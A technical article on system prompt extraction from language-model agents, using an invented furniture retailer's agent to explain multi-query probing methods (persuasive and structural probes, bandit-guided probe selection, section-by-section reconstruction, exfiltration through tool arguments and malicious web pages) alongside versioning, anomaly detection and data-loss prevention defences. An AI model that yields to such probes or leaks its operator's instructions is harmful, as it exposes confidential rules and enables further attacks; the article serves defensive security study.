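# System prompt extraction over many interactions, and versioning, anomaly detection and data-loss prevention as defences

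## What a system prompt is and what its owner can hope to protect

A system prompt is the instructions that the operator of a language-model application places before the user's messages each time the model runs. It sets the model's role and tone, the rules for its answers and the tools it can use. Most operators hide this text from users. Extraction means recovering the text, or its substance, without permission, and an attacker often needs only the chat window that every customer uses.

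Some extractions succeed with a single question, while others take dozens or thousands of queries, few of which look alarming alone. An operator can defend against the slower kind by keeping identifiable versions of the prompt and replacing them (versioning), looking for unusual patterns in queries and document searches (anomaly detection), and inspecting outgoing data for text that should not leave (data-loss prevention, or DLP). How much these measures can achieve depends on where the prompt's text can travel and which parts of it anyone could keep secret.

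### One request through an agent

Larkfield is an invented furniture retailer. Its customer-service agent, a language model that acts through tools, has a system prompt of 1,000 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, so the prompt is about 750 English words long. Roughly 250 tokens cover role and tone, 400 cover refund and escalation rules, 200 cover tool use, and 150 cover requests to refuse. One rule lets the agent approve refunds of up to $60 by itself and send larger ones to a member of staff. The agent has two tools. One searches a document store, which holds help articles, product manuals and some internal staff notes. The other sends email and takes a recipient, a subject and a body.

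A customer writes that a $45 lamp arrived cracked and asks for a refund and a confirmation email. Larkfield's software joins the system prompt and the message into one text, called the context, and runs the model on it. The model first outputs a tool call to search the document store for the policy on damaged goods. The software runs the search and adds the article it finds to the context, a step known as retrieval. It then runs the model again, and the model outputs a call to the email tool, whose arguments are the customer's address, a subject line and two paragraphs of text. The software sends the email, records the result in the context and runs the model a third time to produce the reply that the customer sees.

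The system prompt came at the start of the context in all three runs. A language model generates each token from everything in its context, so the search query, the email and the reply could each have contained words from the prompt. Some models use special delimiters to separate the system prompt from the user's text. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) reports tests in which these delimiters did not prevent extraction.

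### What counts as extraction

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes extraction from three related attacks by the attacker's goal. In prompt injection, the attacker tries to override the operator's instructions. For example, a sentence hidden in a product review might induce the Larkfield agent to approve a $500 refund. In jailbreaking, the attacker tries to get past behavioural or safety restrictions so that the model produces material it would otherwise refuse. User data theft targets other people's information, such as another customer's address, while extraction targets the operator's hidden instructions. An attacker may use an injection or a jailbreak to extract a prompt, but success at one goal does not establish success at another. If Larkfield's testers show that the agent never grants an improper refund,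 they still don't know whether it will recite its refund rules.

Extraction also comes in degrees. For verbatim recovery Zhang and colleagues use two measures. Exact match requires every sentence of the true prompt *p* to appear word for word somewhere in the attacker's guess *g*. Approximate match forgives small differences: it takes the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in the same order in both texts, gaps allowed, and counts a success when

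length of the longest common subsequence of *p* and *g* ÷ length of *p* ≥ 0.9.

For Larkfield that means 900 of the 1,000 tokens in the right order. Both measures depend only on how much of the prompt the guess covers, so a guess can contain any amount of extra text and still pass.

Both measures miss semantic recovery. Suppose an attacker writes that small refunds go through automatically and that a person reviews anything above sixty dollars. The note may share few tokens with Larkfield's prompt and would score low on either measure, yet the attacker knows the rule. Nayan and colleagues count verbatim, near-verbatim and semantically equivalent reconstructions as leakage. A filter that searches for the prompt's wording catches a copy but can miss a paraphrase, and a competitor can use either to imitate the agent.

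### The patient attacker

In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the service computes f_p(q), the model's output given the secret prompt *p* and a query *q*. The attacker sends queries a₁ to a_k and forms a guess

g = reconstruct(f_p(a₁), …, f_p(a_k)),

where "reconstruct" stands for any manipulation of the collected texts. They set *k* at about 100, on the ground that budgets and rate limits hold most attackers to a small number, and the service starts afresh with every query.

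A patient attacker has fewer limits. They may send thousands of queries over weeks, and each query can depend on earlier replies. Nayan and colleagues describe an adaptive attacker who times each query, mixes attempts with harmless requests and learns from both refusals and answers. But they limit this attacker to one session and exclude collusion between accounts. A patient attacker may hold several accounts. This matters a good deal if a detector groups queries by session, because two hundred queries spread over twenty accounts come to ten per account, about as many as a customer with a difficult return might send.

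This attacker can use the interface but has no access to the model weights, the servers or the stored prompt. This black-box assumption excludes some real leaks. Open WebUI, an open-source interface for running language models, sent the administrator's system prompt to the browser of any ordinary user who logged in, as part of a routine request for the list of models. The public vulnerability record, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), lists the severity as 6.5, or medium. Proper access control fixes a flaw like this, but analysing queries would not catch it, because the user never has to ask the model anything.

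### Three ways out

The obvious way for a system prompt to leak is through a reply, and anomaly detection monitors for this by examining the queries that lead up to it. The detector built by Nayan and colleagues uses only the queries, not the replies or the prompt, so it can recognise behaviour associated with extraction but cannot establish that anything has leaked. An operator can add a filter that compares each reply with the prompt before the customer sees it.

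The prompt can also leak through retrieved files, which is a less obvious route. A member of Larkfield's staff may have saved a draft of the prompt among the internal notes, where a well-aimed search would find it. An agent with a memory can also write a summary of its instructions into a file that a later session loads. The defence is to monitor which files are returned, to whom, and after what sort of request.

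Tool arguments are the third exit, and the one most likely to go unnoticed, because the text leaves without appearing in the chat. The Larkfield agent might put its refund rules in an email to an outside address and tell the customer only that the email was sent. DLP inspects the arguments before the tool runs. Versioning lets the operator work out which version of the prompt has leaked and replace it, but doesn't stop the prompt from leaking.

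### Should a prompt be secret at all?

Operators have two reasons for wanting to keep a system prompt secret, and one is that they regard it as valuable property. Many products run on a model that anyone can rent or download, so the prompt is much of what sets the product apart. Zhang and colleagues call it the "secret sauce", note that marketplaces sell prompts, and hold that whoever has the prompt can essentially replicate the product's behaviour. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) likens the prompt to the core logic of conventional software and the model to a general-purpose engine that executes it. Most of the 1,200 public applications examined in the study leaked their prompts, and every leaked prompt contained task specifications and operating rules from which an attacker could rebuild the application's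 function. F5's security training *Module 7* compares the impact to the disclosure of sensitive source code.

The other reason is that a prompt can reveal the operator's controls to an attacker. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, by the training company SecureFlag, gives the hypothetical example of a support chatbot whose prompt names the customer tier that gets premium handling. An attacker who reads the name can pose as a member of that tier. Yang and colleagues cite a real case involving the Windsurf coding agent, in which attackers could use leaked prompt logic to abuse a poorly protected tool for reading web addresses and steal configuration files. Attackers can also learn about the controls without a leaked prompt. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, lists questions about an assistant's tools, roles and refusals that look harmless individually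 but together reveal the application's design. Meiri works for Akamai, which sells a detector for such probing, so the emphasis is unsurprising, but the point about accumulation still holds.

The best-known opposing view comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes widely used lists of software risks. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP says that the prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that operators should not use it as a security control. On this view, a leak exposes an earlier design mistake, such as storing a password in the prompt or relying on a banking chatbot to enforce a $5,000 daily transfer limit that a customer who knows about it can exceed. OWASP advises operators to keep sensitive data in systems the model cannot reach directly, avoid relying on the prompt for strict control of behaviour, inspect outputs with an independent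 system, and enforce permissions in deterministic code that auditors can check. It adds that attackers will almost certainly work out many of the prompt's restrictions by using the application, even if they never see the exact wording.

OWASP has since widened the entry and renamed it "hidden context exposure" in the 2026 edition of its list, which OWASP (2026) dates to August 3. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with OWASP, lists what the new category covers: the system prompt, tool schemas (the descriptions of each tool and its parameters), developer instructions and policy text. The advice is similar. Developers should assume that outsiders can discover all of this, keep credentials out of it, and never make it the sole control over authorisation or policy. For Larkfield, the category now includes the description of the email tool,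 even if that description sits outside the 1,000-token system prompt.

Vendors have not agreed on how serious a leak is. When Yang and colleagues reported their findings to six platforms, Alibaba and Baidu classed them as medium-severity vulnerabilities, and the other four assigned no severity level. SecureFlag rates leaks from informational to critical, depending on what the hidden context contains and how much the application relies on keeping it secret.

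Much of the dispute can be settled by asking what Larkfield would lose if its prompt leaked. If the prompt had contained the password for the email service, the attacker would now have it, so OWASP is plainly right to recommend keeping passwords out of prompts. The $60 refund limit is a harder case. If only the prompt enforces it, someone will eventually talk the agent into exceeding it, even without a leak. Enforcing it in the refund system prevents that, but a dishonest customer who knows the limit can still file claims for $59. Escalation triggers and fraud criteria also lose some of their value once people know them, however strictly software applies them. OWASP partly concedes this, since it describes internal decision rules as information that should stay confidential and advises operators to store them outside the prompt.

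Moving the figure from the prompt to the refund system would give Larkfield only limited protection, because customers could still work it out from the agent's behaviour. A customer who could freely try claims between $1 and $500, halving the range each time, would find the threshold to the dollar in about nine attempts. Customers could likewise infer the prompt's other rules to the extent that those rules affect what the agent does, and a rule with no effect on behaviour has little reason to be in the prompt.

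Some developers publish their system prompts. Anthropic has done so for its consumer Claude apps since August 2024, and xAI began posting its Grok prompts after two incidents in which someone changed a prompt without authorisation, according to *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. An xAI engineer said the company published its prompts on the principle that users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do, a remark the software developer Simon Willison quoted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (July 2025). Willison also passed on a report that one Grok model was withholding its prompt, though he later thought this might be a display bug. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6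 and 4.7* (April 2026), he called Anthropic the only major laboratory to publish the prompts of its chat products, which conflicts with the institute's finding about xAI five months earlier.

Even Anthropic's disclosure is partial. According to its documentation page *System prompts*, the published text is one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search off, and other versions are not published. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, adds that the prompts for the agent products Claude Code and Cowork are missing, along with the instructions for particular tools. These examples show that a large product can survive with much of its prompt public, but they are weaker evidence about a firm like Larkfield, which rents its model from another company and has no comparable asset besides the prompt and its data.

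Larkfield can protect its credentials completely by never putting them in the prompt. It cannot stop a determined customer from inferring many of its rules, but it can make this slow and conspicuous. The full text of the prompt, all 1,000 tokens in order, is harder to protect than the credentials but easier than the rules. Technical defences can help most here, because no one needs to see the text to use the agent normally, and its wording is distinctive enough for software to recognise in the agent's output.

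## How a patient attacker rebuilds the prompt

Suppose a customer asks Larkfield's agent about its instructions and gets back three paragraphs on refunds. The model may have copied them from its system prompt or made them up, since a language model can write plausible refund rules for any shop. The customer cannot tell which from a single reply. An attacker therefore needs to get more text and separate the genuine from the invented, and can do both with one simple loop.

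The attacker sends a probe, a query meant to draw out part of the prompt. They compare the reply with earlier ones, keep what recurs, and choose the next probe to fill the gaps. If four differently worded probes all return a $60 limit but give four different accounts of the fraud rules, the attacker keeps the limit, discards the fraud accounts and asks about fraud in a different way. The method assumes that the real prompt stays the same between queries while the model's inventions vary. This is often true, but a model can also invent the same thing every time, which matters a great deal when judging the most striking results below.

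### Kinds of probe, and why they work

The simplest probe asks for the system prompt directly, but most others disguise their aim. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker called JustAsk and sorts its single-message probes into two families. Structural probes ask for an unusual form of output, such as another language or a data format, or set the request inside a role or a document. They work because a model trained to refuse the direct request may not have learned to refuse an unusual one. Persuasive probes give the model a reason to comply, such as a claim of authority, a deadline or a favour to return. They exploit a conflict between training for helpfulness and training for discretion.

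Other probes run over several messages. Some start with a small request and enlarge it step by step. Some start with an excessive request, then make a smaller one that seems modest by comparison, and others have the model do unrelated work first.

All of this depends on the model being able to copy its context accurately. In *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024) investigated why models can do this. They found that prompts leak more readily when they have low perplexity, meaning that the model rates the text as probable, so familiar wording is easier to recover than strange wording. They also examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In three successful extractions, some attention components linked each prompt token to the token that came next in the copy. In three failed extractions, those links almost vanished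 beyond the first two layers. Six cases are too few to establish a mechanism, but they fit the idea that a suitable request triggers something close to plain copying.

Liang and colleagues found that longer prompts were harder to recover whole but easier to recover in part. With Llama-2-7B and prompts averaging 663 tokens, the attacks almost always obtained some run of 12 consecutive tokens. A patient attacker who gets a different fragment from each reply can join the fragments where they overlap. The researchers were surprised that the attacks sometimes recovered complete tool descriptions in a structured data format at lengths where they almost never recovered complete natural-language instructions. In Larkfield's prompt, the 200 tokens on tool use may therefore be easier to copy exactly than the 400 on refunds.

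### Early attacks

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues automated every step of the loop except the last, which is changing the probes in response to the answers. They wrote five probes by hand, used GPT-4 to paraphrase them into another 100, and sent them all to every target except GPT-4, where they used only the 15 best to save money. A second model, trained on 16,000 extractions, compared the replies and estimated how much of the true prompt each one contained. The attack recovered at least 90% of the tokens for 68% to 95% of prompts, depending on which of 11 language models it targeted. On most models, more than 90% of confident estimates were correct.

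The researchers also tried a version of this on commercial products, where they usually had no original prompt for comparison. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they had a public copy. Their extractions in several languages agreed with one another, but lacked three sentences from the public copy and included one that wasn't in it. They thought it plausible that Anthropic had since changed the prompt, which would make the extracted text more current than the public copy.

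In *PLEAK*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm to generate probes instead of writing them by hand. They set up imitation applications on a model they controlled, with prompts they knew, and the algorithm adjusted a probe's tokens until the imitations output their prompts. It first targeted the opening few tokens of each prompt, then longer and longer stretches. They sent several of the finished probes to a real application and kept the text the replies had in common. On 50 applications hosted by Poe, a chatbot platform, they recovered the exact prompt in 68% of cases, compared with 20% for handwritten probes. In the same year, Agarwal and colleagues at Salesforce studied leakage over several turns of a conversation in *Prompt Leakage effect and mitigation strategies for multi-turn LLM Applications*.

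### How JustAsk chooses its next probe

JustAsk completes the loop by letting the replies determine what to try next. It is a code agent, meaning a model that writes and runs programs, and it works from a fixed stock of 28 probe types, 14 for single messages and 14 for sequences. It does not invent new types. For each target it learns which of them to use, with a rule from the study of bandit problems, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between the slot machine that has paid best and others that are still barely tried. Each probe type *s* receives a score:

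score(*s*) = r̄ₛ + *c* √(ln *N* ÷ nₛ)

Here r̄ₛ is the success rate of type *s* so far, *N* is the total number of attempts, nₛ is the number that used type *s*, and *c* is a constant, which Zheng and colleagues set to √2. The agent uses the type with the highest score. A type scores higher if it has worked often (the first term) or if its success rate is still uncertain (the second).

Suppose an attacker has made ten attempts with three types of probe. A translation probe has worked in three of six attempts and scores 1.38. A role-play probe has worked in one of three and scores 1.57. A two-message sequence has failed in its only attempt but has the highest score, 2.15, so the rule selects it next. If it fails again, its score drops to 1.55, and the role-play probe comes next.

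In the experiments, the rule could guide fewer choices than this suggests. JustAsk had 28 types and only 20 attempts per target, and the published procedure stops at the first success. Untried types all have nₛ = 0, so the formula cannot rank them against each other. The agent must therefore have made many of its choices by reasoning about the target, which the design includes as a separate step.

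Zheng and colleagues tested the selection rule on Claude Sonnet 4 with a prompt they knew. They measured how close each extracted prompt was in meaning to the real one by the cosine similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the texts), on which identical texts score 1. With three attempts, an agent that simply asked scored 0.801 and JustAsk scored 0.756. With five attempts, JustAsk reached 0.867 while the simple agent stayed at 0.800. Choosing probes at random took ten attempts to match JustAsk's five-attempt score. They also compared JustAsk on six other models with an agent that had no stock of probes. JustAsk scored higher on five and averaged 10.6% better across all six, but on four the difference was no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

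Fixed lists of probes also remain competitive with adaptive attacks on easy targets. With three attempts each, Raccoon, a published catalogue of handwritten probes, scored 0.950 on DeepSeek V3, while JustAsk scored 0.752. On GPT-4o, the most resistant of the four models compared, JustAsk scored 0.727 and Raccoon 0.701. Adaptation seems to help mainly when the first few requests fail, and JustAsk's lead was small even on GPT-4o.

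### What the 100% success rate measures

JustAsk succeeded against all 41 commercial models it attacked. It took an average of 4.8 turns for the 12 closed models, which users can reach only through a provider's service. It took 2.4 turns for the 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 1.3 for the six fine-tunes, which are community modifications of existing models.

Zheng and colleagues mostly had no original prompts for comparison, so they defined success as consistency between replies. They averaged two similarity scores, one between replies to the same probe and one between replies to different probes, and counted any average of at least 0.7 as a success. This test needs at least three replies, so a mean of 1.3 turns cannot include confirmation. Raising the threshold lowers the success rate to 90.2% at 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85.

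An attacker can also get a high score without learning much. The researchers classified the recovery from only one of the 41 models (2%), xAI's Grok, as verbatim. Another 29% were strong reconstructions with specific rules and priorities. The remaining 68% were weak, and contained little more than the model's identity and a general commitment to being helpful, harmless and honest. The paper illustrates its measure with two replies of this generic kind, which score 0.891, but nearly any modern assistant could produce such a pair, whatever its system prompt contained.

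The records also have gaps. According to a note on the full results, the researchers recorded same-probe agreement for two models and between-probe agreement for 32, but the results give both figures for all 41. The log for MiniMax M2.1 shows one attempt and no further validation.

A more basic doubt is whether all the targets had a system prompt to extract. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. A developer who calls a model this way normally supplies the system prompt. If the developer leaves it out and the provider adds nothing, the model has no hidden instructions, and when asked about them it can only describe habits acquired in training.

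Several results fit that explanation. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, which the researchers attribute to training on text from other companies' models. StepFun's Step3 named three developers depending on the probe and still passed, with a score of 0.770. One reply from Claude Opus 4.5 denied that any verbatim document existed. An 11-turn attack on GPT-5.2-codex, counted as a success, ended with a template that the probes had requested as fiction. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how closely it matched a real prompt.

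In reply, the paper offers three checks against outside evidence. The first compares the prompt extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast with one that xAI had published, and finds a similarity of 0.89. This is good evidence that a provider can add a prompt to an API call and that JustAsk can recover it. The second check uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which delegates work to subagents. The main agent disclosed its prompt at the first request, but the subagents refused until the researchers had the main agent apply extraction strategies to them. This yielded all five prompts, 6,973 tokens in total. One subagent's extracted prompt had a similarity of 0.94 with text that others had unpacked from the software. However, Claude Code is a product with a real system prompt, so this result does not settle what happens with a bare API. The third check, that the extracted prompts have the structure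 expected of a system prompt, is weak because a model could have learned that structure from its training data.

Zheng and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and true similarity when they knew the prompt. This supports using the score when a prompt exists. A more informative check would be to run an open-weight model with an empty system prompt and see whether it passed the 0.7 threshold, but none of the three checks does this. The result for the 41 models probably mixes real extractions with an unknown number of consistent self-descriptions.

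The tests on five production assistants avoid this problem because these are finished products. The table shows the similarity to the reference prompt, with up to 15 attempts for JustAsk.

| Assistant | Prompt available in public source code | JustAsk | Raccoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| Codex CLI | Yes | 0.671 | 0.589 |
| Cursor Agent CLI | No | 0.621 | 0.618 |
| Perplexity Sonar | No | 0.680 | 0.450 |
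| Copilot CLI | No | 0.669 | 0.455 |

The average was 0.703 for JustAsk and 0.606 for Raccoon, and adding Raccoon's probes to JustAsk raised JustAsk's average to 0.724. The first two rows are the strongest evidence because anyone can check the reference text. Except for Gemini CLI, the scores are well below what a copy would get. They are more believable than the 100%, and they still imply that an outsider can learn a good deal about how a commercial agent works.

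### Longer prompts and hidden reasoning

Production agents often have much longer prompts than Larkfield's, and their users see less of what the model produces. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined both obstacles in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*. They assembled 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from simple personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000, and tested an older attack by Liang and colleagues on them. The attack became less accurate as the prompts became longer and more structured, and also when a script removed the model's intermediate reasoning and tool calls and returned only the final answer, as many products do.

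Their own attack, ExtraHerO, exploits the layout that agents' prompts tend to share. It starts from a blank form with fields for the agent's role, task, input format, workflow, output format, tools and constraints. The attack first fills in a rough draft of the whole form, then works through it section by section. For each section, one model writes a probe. A second model reads the reply, revises the draft and lists what is still missing, and the first model uses this list to write the next probe. Later probes include text recovered earlier, so each new question appears to continue from what the target has already disclosed.

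A third model decides when to stop. After each round it calculates

gain = distinct tokens new to the draft ÷ distinct tokens in the previous draft.

If a draft of Larkfield's prompt had 300 distinct tokens and the next round added 30, the gain would be 0.10. The attack stops once the gain has stayed below a threshold for several rounds and the list of missing items has also stopped changing. A threshold of 0.15 works best. If the list has stopped changing but new text keeps arriving, the attack treats that text as probably invented and restarts with a different approach. This partly addresses the weakness of simple agreement, because it gives the attacker a reason to distrust a target that keeps producing new text.

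ExtraHerO is better at recovering the design of a prompt than its text. On chatbots built with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, its reconstructions scored an average of 75.1 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the real prompts, compared with 62.6 for the next best attack. They contained 31% of the keywords that define a prompt's structure, such as tool names and constraints, compared with 20%. But on one standard measure of shared wording, ExtraHerO scored 5.0, while two much simpler attacks scored about 11.3.

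The section-by-section method contributes less than repeated revision. When Li and colleagues added the components one at a time, revision produced most of the improvement, raising similarity from 28.9 to 75.0 and keyword recovery from 1% to 17%. Adding only the division into sections then reduced keyword recovery to 14%. The sections helped only when the stopping and restarting rules were added too, with keyword recovery reaching 21% and similarity 78.3.

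The researchers then attacked six interface agents, which operate a phone, a web browser or a desktop computer by reading the screen and clicking or typing. The attacker wrote the probes as visible text on a malicious web page, and the agent typed its answers into a field on the same page. If the agent refused or stopped, the attacker started a new session. ExtraHerO had the highest similarity scores of any attack on all six agents, ranging from 78.0 to 86.8. But the direct-request attack, which recovered no structural keywords from any agent, still scored between 52.6 and 62.9, so a score in the fifties can mean complete failure. ExtraHerO's keyword recovery varied much more than its similarity scores, from 4% for SeeAct, a web agent with very long tool descriptions, to 77% for MobileAgent.

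These attacks sent the prompt out through a tool argument, which a filter on chat replies would not check. They were demonstrated on an old model, and newer models may be harder or easier to attack this way.

### Inference from ordinary answers

An attacker can also infer a prompt from the agent's behaviour without asking for it, as with the $60 refund limit. The best-known method, output2prompt, comes from a 2024 paper by Collin Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*. The attacker asks the target a fixed set of questions and gives the answers to a separate inversion model, which reconstructs a prompt that could have produced them. If Larkfield's agent mentioned a member of staff whenever a refund was large, the reconstruction might include an escalation rule, even though no reply had mentioned any instructions.

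So far the reconstructions have been poor. Li and colleagues tested output2prompt with four questions inviting the chatbot to describe itself. It had an average similarity of 41.0 and found 0.3% of the structural keywords. In Zheng and colleagues' trial on five production assistants, it averaged 0.420, the lowest of the four methods. Answers to a few general questions reflect only a few of a prompt's rules. A rule about cracked lamps, for example, has no effect on the output until someone mentions a cracked lamp. A patient attacker could ask about many more situations, but neither test measured how much that would help.

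An attacker who infers the prompt gives the defender little to notice. When Li and colleagues told the model in its system prompt to reject requests for its instructions, ExtraHerO's keyword recovery fell from 50% to 15%, while output2prompt's similarity score barely changed, from 42.4 to 43.2. Output2prompt's score was already low, so it had little room to fall, but an instruction to refuse suspicious requests is still unlikely to stop an attacker who doesn't make any.

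Even a poor reconstruction may help an attacker. Li and colleagues inserted recovered prompts into later prompt-injection attacks. The attacks succeeded 13% of the time without a recovered prompt, 41% with output2prompt's reconstructions, which contained almost none of the structural keywords, and 77% with ExtraHerO's. The injections that included a recovered prompt used different wording from the one that did not, so some of the improvement probably came from the wording rather than from knowledge of the prompt.

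### When patience matters

Evidence from other attacks on agents suggests that spreading an attempt over several turns can make it much more likely to succeed. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments. It covers five kinds of long attack, none of which is prompt extraction. In one kind, the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Planting them gradually instead of in a single message raised the success rate from 62.5% to 79.9% on GPT-4o and from 2.1% to 21.5% on GPT-5.1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted both versions every time. But when attackers split a forbidden task into tool calls that each looked harmless, they succeeded against the same model in 73.3% of cases. Jiang and colleagues also found that extra turns helped the attacker more than extra rounds of rewording.

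The most direct evidence on extraction itself comes from JustAsk's 41 targets. Zheng and colleagues report that a single request inviting the model to reflect on itself worked on 33 of them, and that the other eight needed sequences of several turns. The exact split is uncertain. They describe these eight as mainly GPT models, but their full results list only one GPT model among them. They also classify OpenAI's o1 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro as single-request cases in one place and as multi-turn cases in another. The log for Sonar Pro supports the multi-turn classification, since direct requests failed before a six-turn sequence worked.

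Still, the general picture is probably right, and it affects what an operator should fix first. Against most of these models, the attacker needed further turns only to confirm and complete what the first reply had revealed. A system that watches for suspicious sequences would have had little to analyse before that reply was sent. If Larkfield's agent discloses its refund rules at the first request, detecting slow attacks will help the company very little until it has dealt with the fast one.

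## Estimating how many queries an extraction needs

If an attacker can't extract the agent's prompt from one reply, Larkfield needs to know how many replies the attacker would have to collect, because that number determines whether a daily query limit is worth having. Information theory gives a minimum, which depends on how much the attacker doesn't know about the prompt and how much of that each reply can reveal.

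### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A text that is equally likely to be any of *K* candidates has an entropy of log₂ *K* bits. If Larkfield's refund limit is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 500, its entropy is log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, which is why repeatedly halving the range finds it in about nine attempts.

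Leakage per query, written *I*, is the mutual information between one reply and the hidden prompt, which is the average amount by which seeing the reply reduces uncertainty about the prompt. A reply that places the refund limit in the lower half of the range conveys one bit, leaving 250 candidates, or about 8 bits of uncertainty. Three paragraphs on delivery times that would read the same under any system prompt convey nothing about it.

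### The bound

Suppose the attacker sends *N* queries and then states the whole prompt, with an error probability of at most ε. They began with log₂ *K* bits of uncertainty. If each reply conveys at most *I* bits, they learn at most *N* × *I* bits in total.

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, determines how much they must have learned. Someone who is wrong no more than a fraction ε of the time can have at most 1 + ε·log₂ *K* bits of uncertainty left. The 1 allows for doubt about whether the guess is right, and the other term for doubt about which other candidate is correct when it is wrong. Subtracting this remainder from the starting uncertainty gives

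*N* × *I* ≥ (1 − ε)·log₂ *K* − 1,

and therefore

*N* ≥ ((1 − ε)·log₂ *K* − 1) ÷ *I*.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) derive this form of the bound in *Bits Leaked per Query* for hidden strings such as system prompts. They assume that, for a given prompt, the replies are independent and follow the same distribution. An attacker who chooses each question based on earlier answers breaks that assumption, but the bound still holds if *I* is the most that any reply could convey at any stage of the attack. *The Query Channel* (2026), a paper about methods for explaining a model's output, proves more generally that *T* adaptively chosen questions convey at most *T* times the capacity of one.

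### A 2,000-bit prompt

Larkfield's prompt has 1,000 tokens. Assume that an attacker who knows how such prompts usually read has 2 bits of uncertainty per token, or 2,000 bits in total, and that all candidate prompts are equally likely. (If each token were equally likely to be any of 100,000, the total would be about 16,600 bits, but refund policies are much more predictable.) With ε = 0.1, the attacker must learn 0.9 × 2,000 − 1 = 1,799 bits. The table assumes a limit of 20 queries per account per day.

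| Most that one reply can leak | Minimum queries | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 bits | 1 | 1 day | 1 day |
| 20 bits | 90 | 5 days | 1 day |
| 0.5 bit | 3,598 | 180 days | 18 days |

The top row represents a single reply that contains the complete prompt. The 20-bit row corresponds to ten new tokens of prompt text in each reply, at 2 bits per token. An attacker gets half a bit from a yes-or-no answer they could have predicted 89% of the time. Using ten accounts cuts the time to a tenth because the prompt is the same for all of them and the attacker can pool the answers.

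Larkfield should treat these figures as lower bounds, not forecasts. A real attacker wastes queries on refusals, repetition and invented text, so they may need many more than 90 or 3,598. The bounds also depend on their assumptions. If one reply in the 180 days quotes a paragraph of the prompt, the half-bit limit on leakage did not hold. An attacker who already has an old copy starts with far fewer than 2,000 unknown bits, and replacing the prompt during an attack restores uncertainty only about the parts that change.

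### Short secrets

The minimum is easiest to approach when the secret is short and the agent answers narrow questions. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, examine an assistant that can search a company's confidential documents. They use a simpler version of the same bound, in which the number of queries needed to remove all uncertainty is at least the secret's entropy divided by the leakage per query. For example, a nine-digit project code has about 30 bits of entropy, so finding it requires about 30 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Working one digit at a time can take up to four questions per digit, or 36 in total. They report that about *n* questions recovered an *n*-bit secret, such as an access key, more than 99% of the time.

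In another simulation by Balashov and colleagues, an attacker reconstructed a 500-word report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns. That is about 22 correct words per turn, or 60 bits under the assumptions used for Larkfield, so an estimate of 20 bits per reply is not excessive. However, the evidence is weak because they give few details of these trials, their graph of leakage over time is only an illustration, and the paper refers to an appendix that it doesn't contain. They also studied retrieved documents rather than system prompts.

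Their treatment of detection is more useful. They model an attacker who wants information without being flagged, and who therefore avoids the most revealing questions. A detector can then reduce leakage without catching anyone. If fear of detection pushed Larkfield's attacker from questions that reveal 20 bits to questions that reveal half a bit, the minimum number of queries would rise fortyfold. The attacker would also look more like an ordinary customer and so be harder to detect.

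### A general formula that fails

Kaneko and Baldwin also propose a simpler bound, which they apply to any kind of target and make the headline result of their paper:

*N* ≥ log₂(1/ε) ÷ *I*.

The formula cannot be right for yes-or-no targets. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Larkfield's agent can approve any refunds by itself, considers both answers equally likely, and knows that the agent always answers truthfully. One reply provides the one bit needed, with no error. For ε = 0.01, however, the formula requires 6.6 bits and therefore seven queries.

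The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Fano's inequality implies that the attacker must learn at least the target's entropy minus an allowance for error. Kaneko and Baldwin show that the allowance is smaller than log₂(1/ε), then conclude that the attacker must learn at least log₂(1/ε), which doesn't follow. For a yes-or-no target with equally likely answers, the correct bound is

*N* ≥ (1 − *h*(ε)) ÷ *I*,

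where *h*(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. At ε = 0.01 and one bit per reply, this comes to 0.92, so one query is enough.

A term like log₂(1/ε) belongs in the calculation when replies are unreliable. If the agent told the truth only 60% of the time, the attacker would have to repeat the question, and greater confidence would require more repetitions. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) gives a lower bound with two terms. The first is the initial uncertainty divided by the most information that one observation can provide. The second grows with the confidence required and is inversely proportional to the greatest divergence, a measure of how decisively one observation can separate the candidates. With a perfectly reliable answer, the divergence is infinite and the second term disappears.

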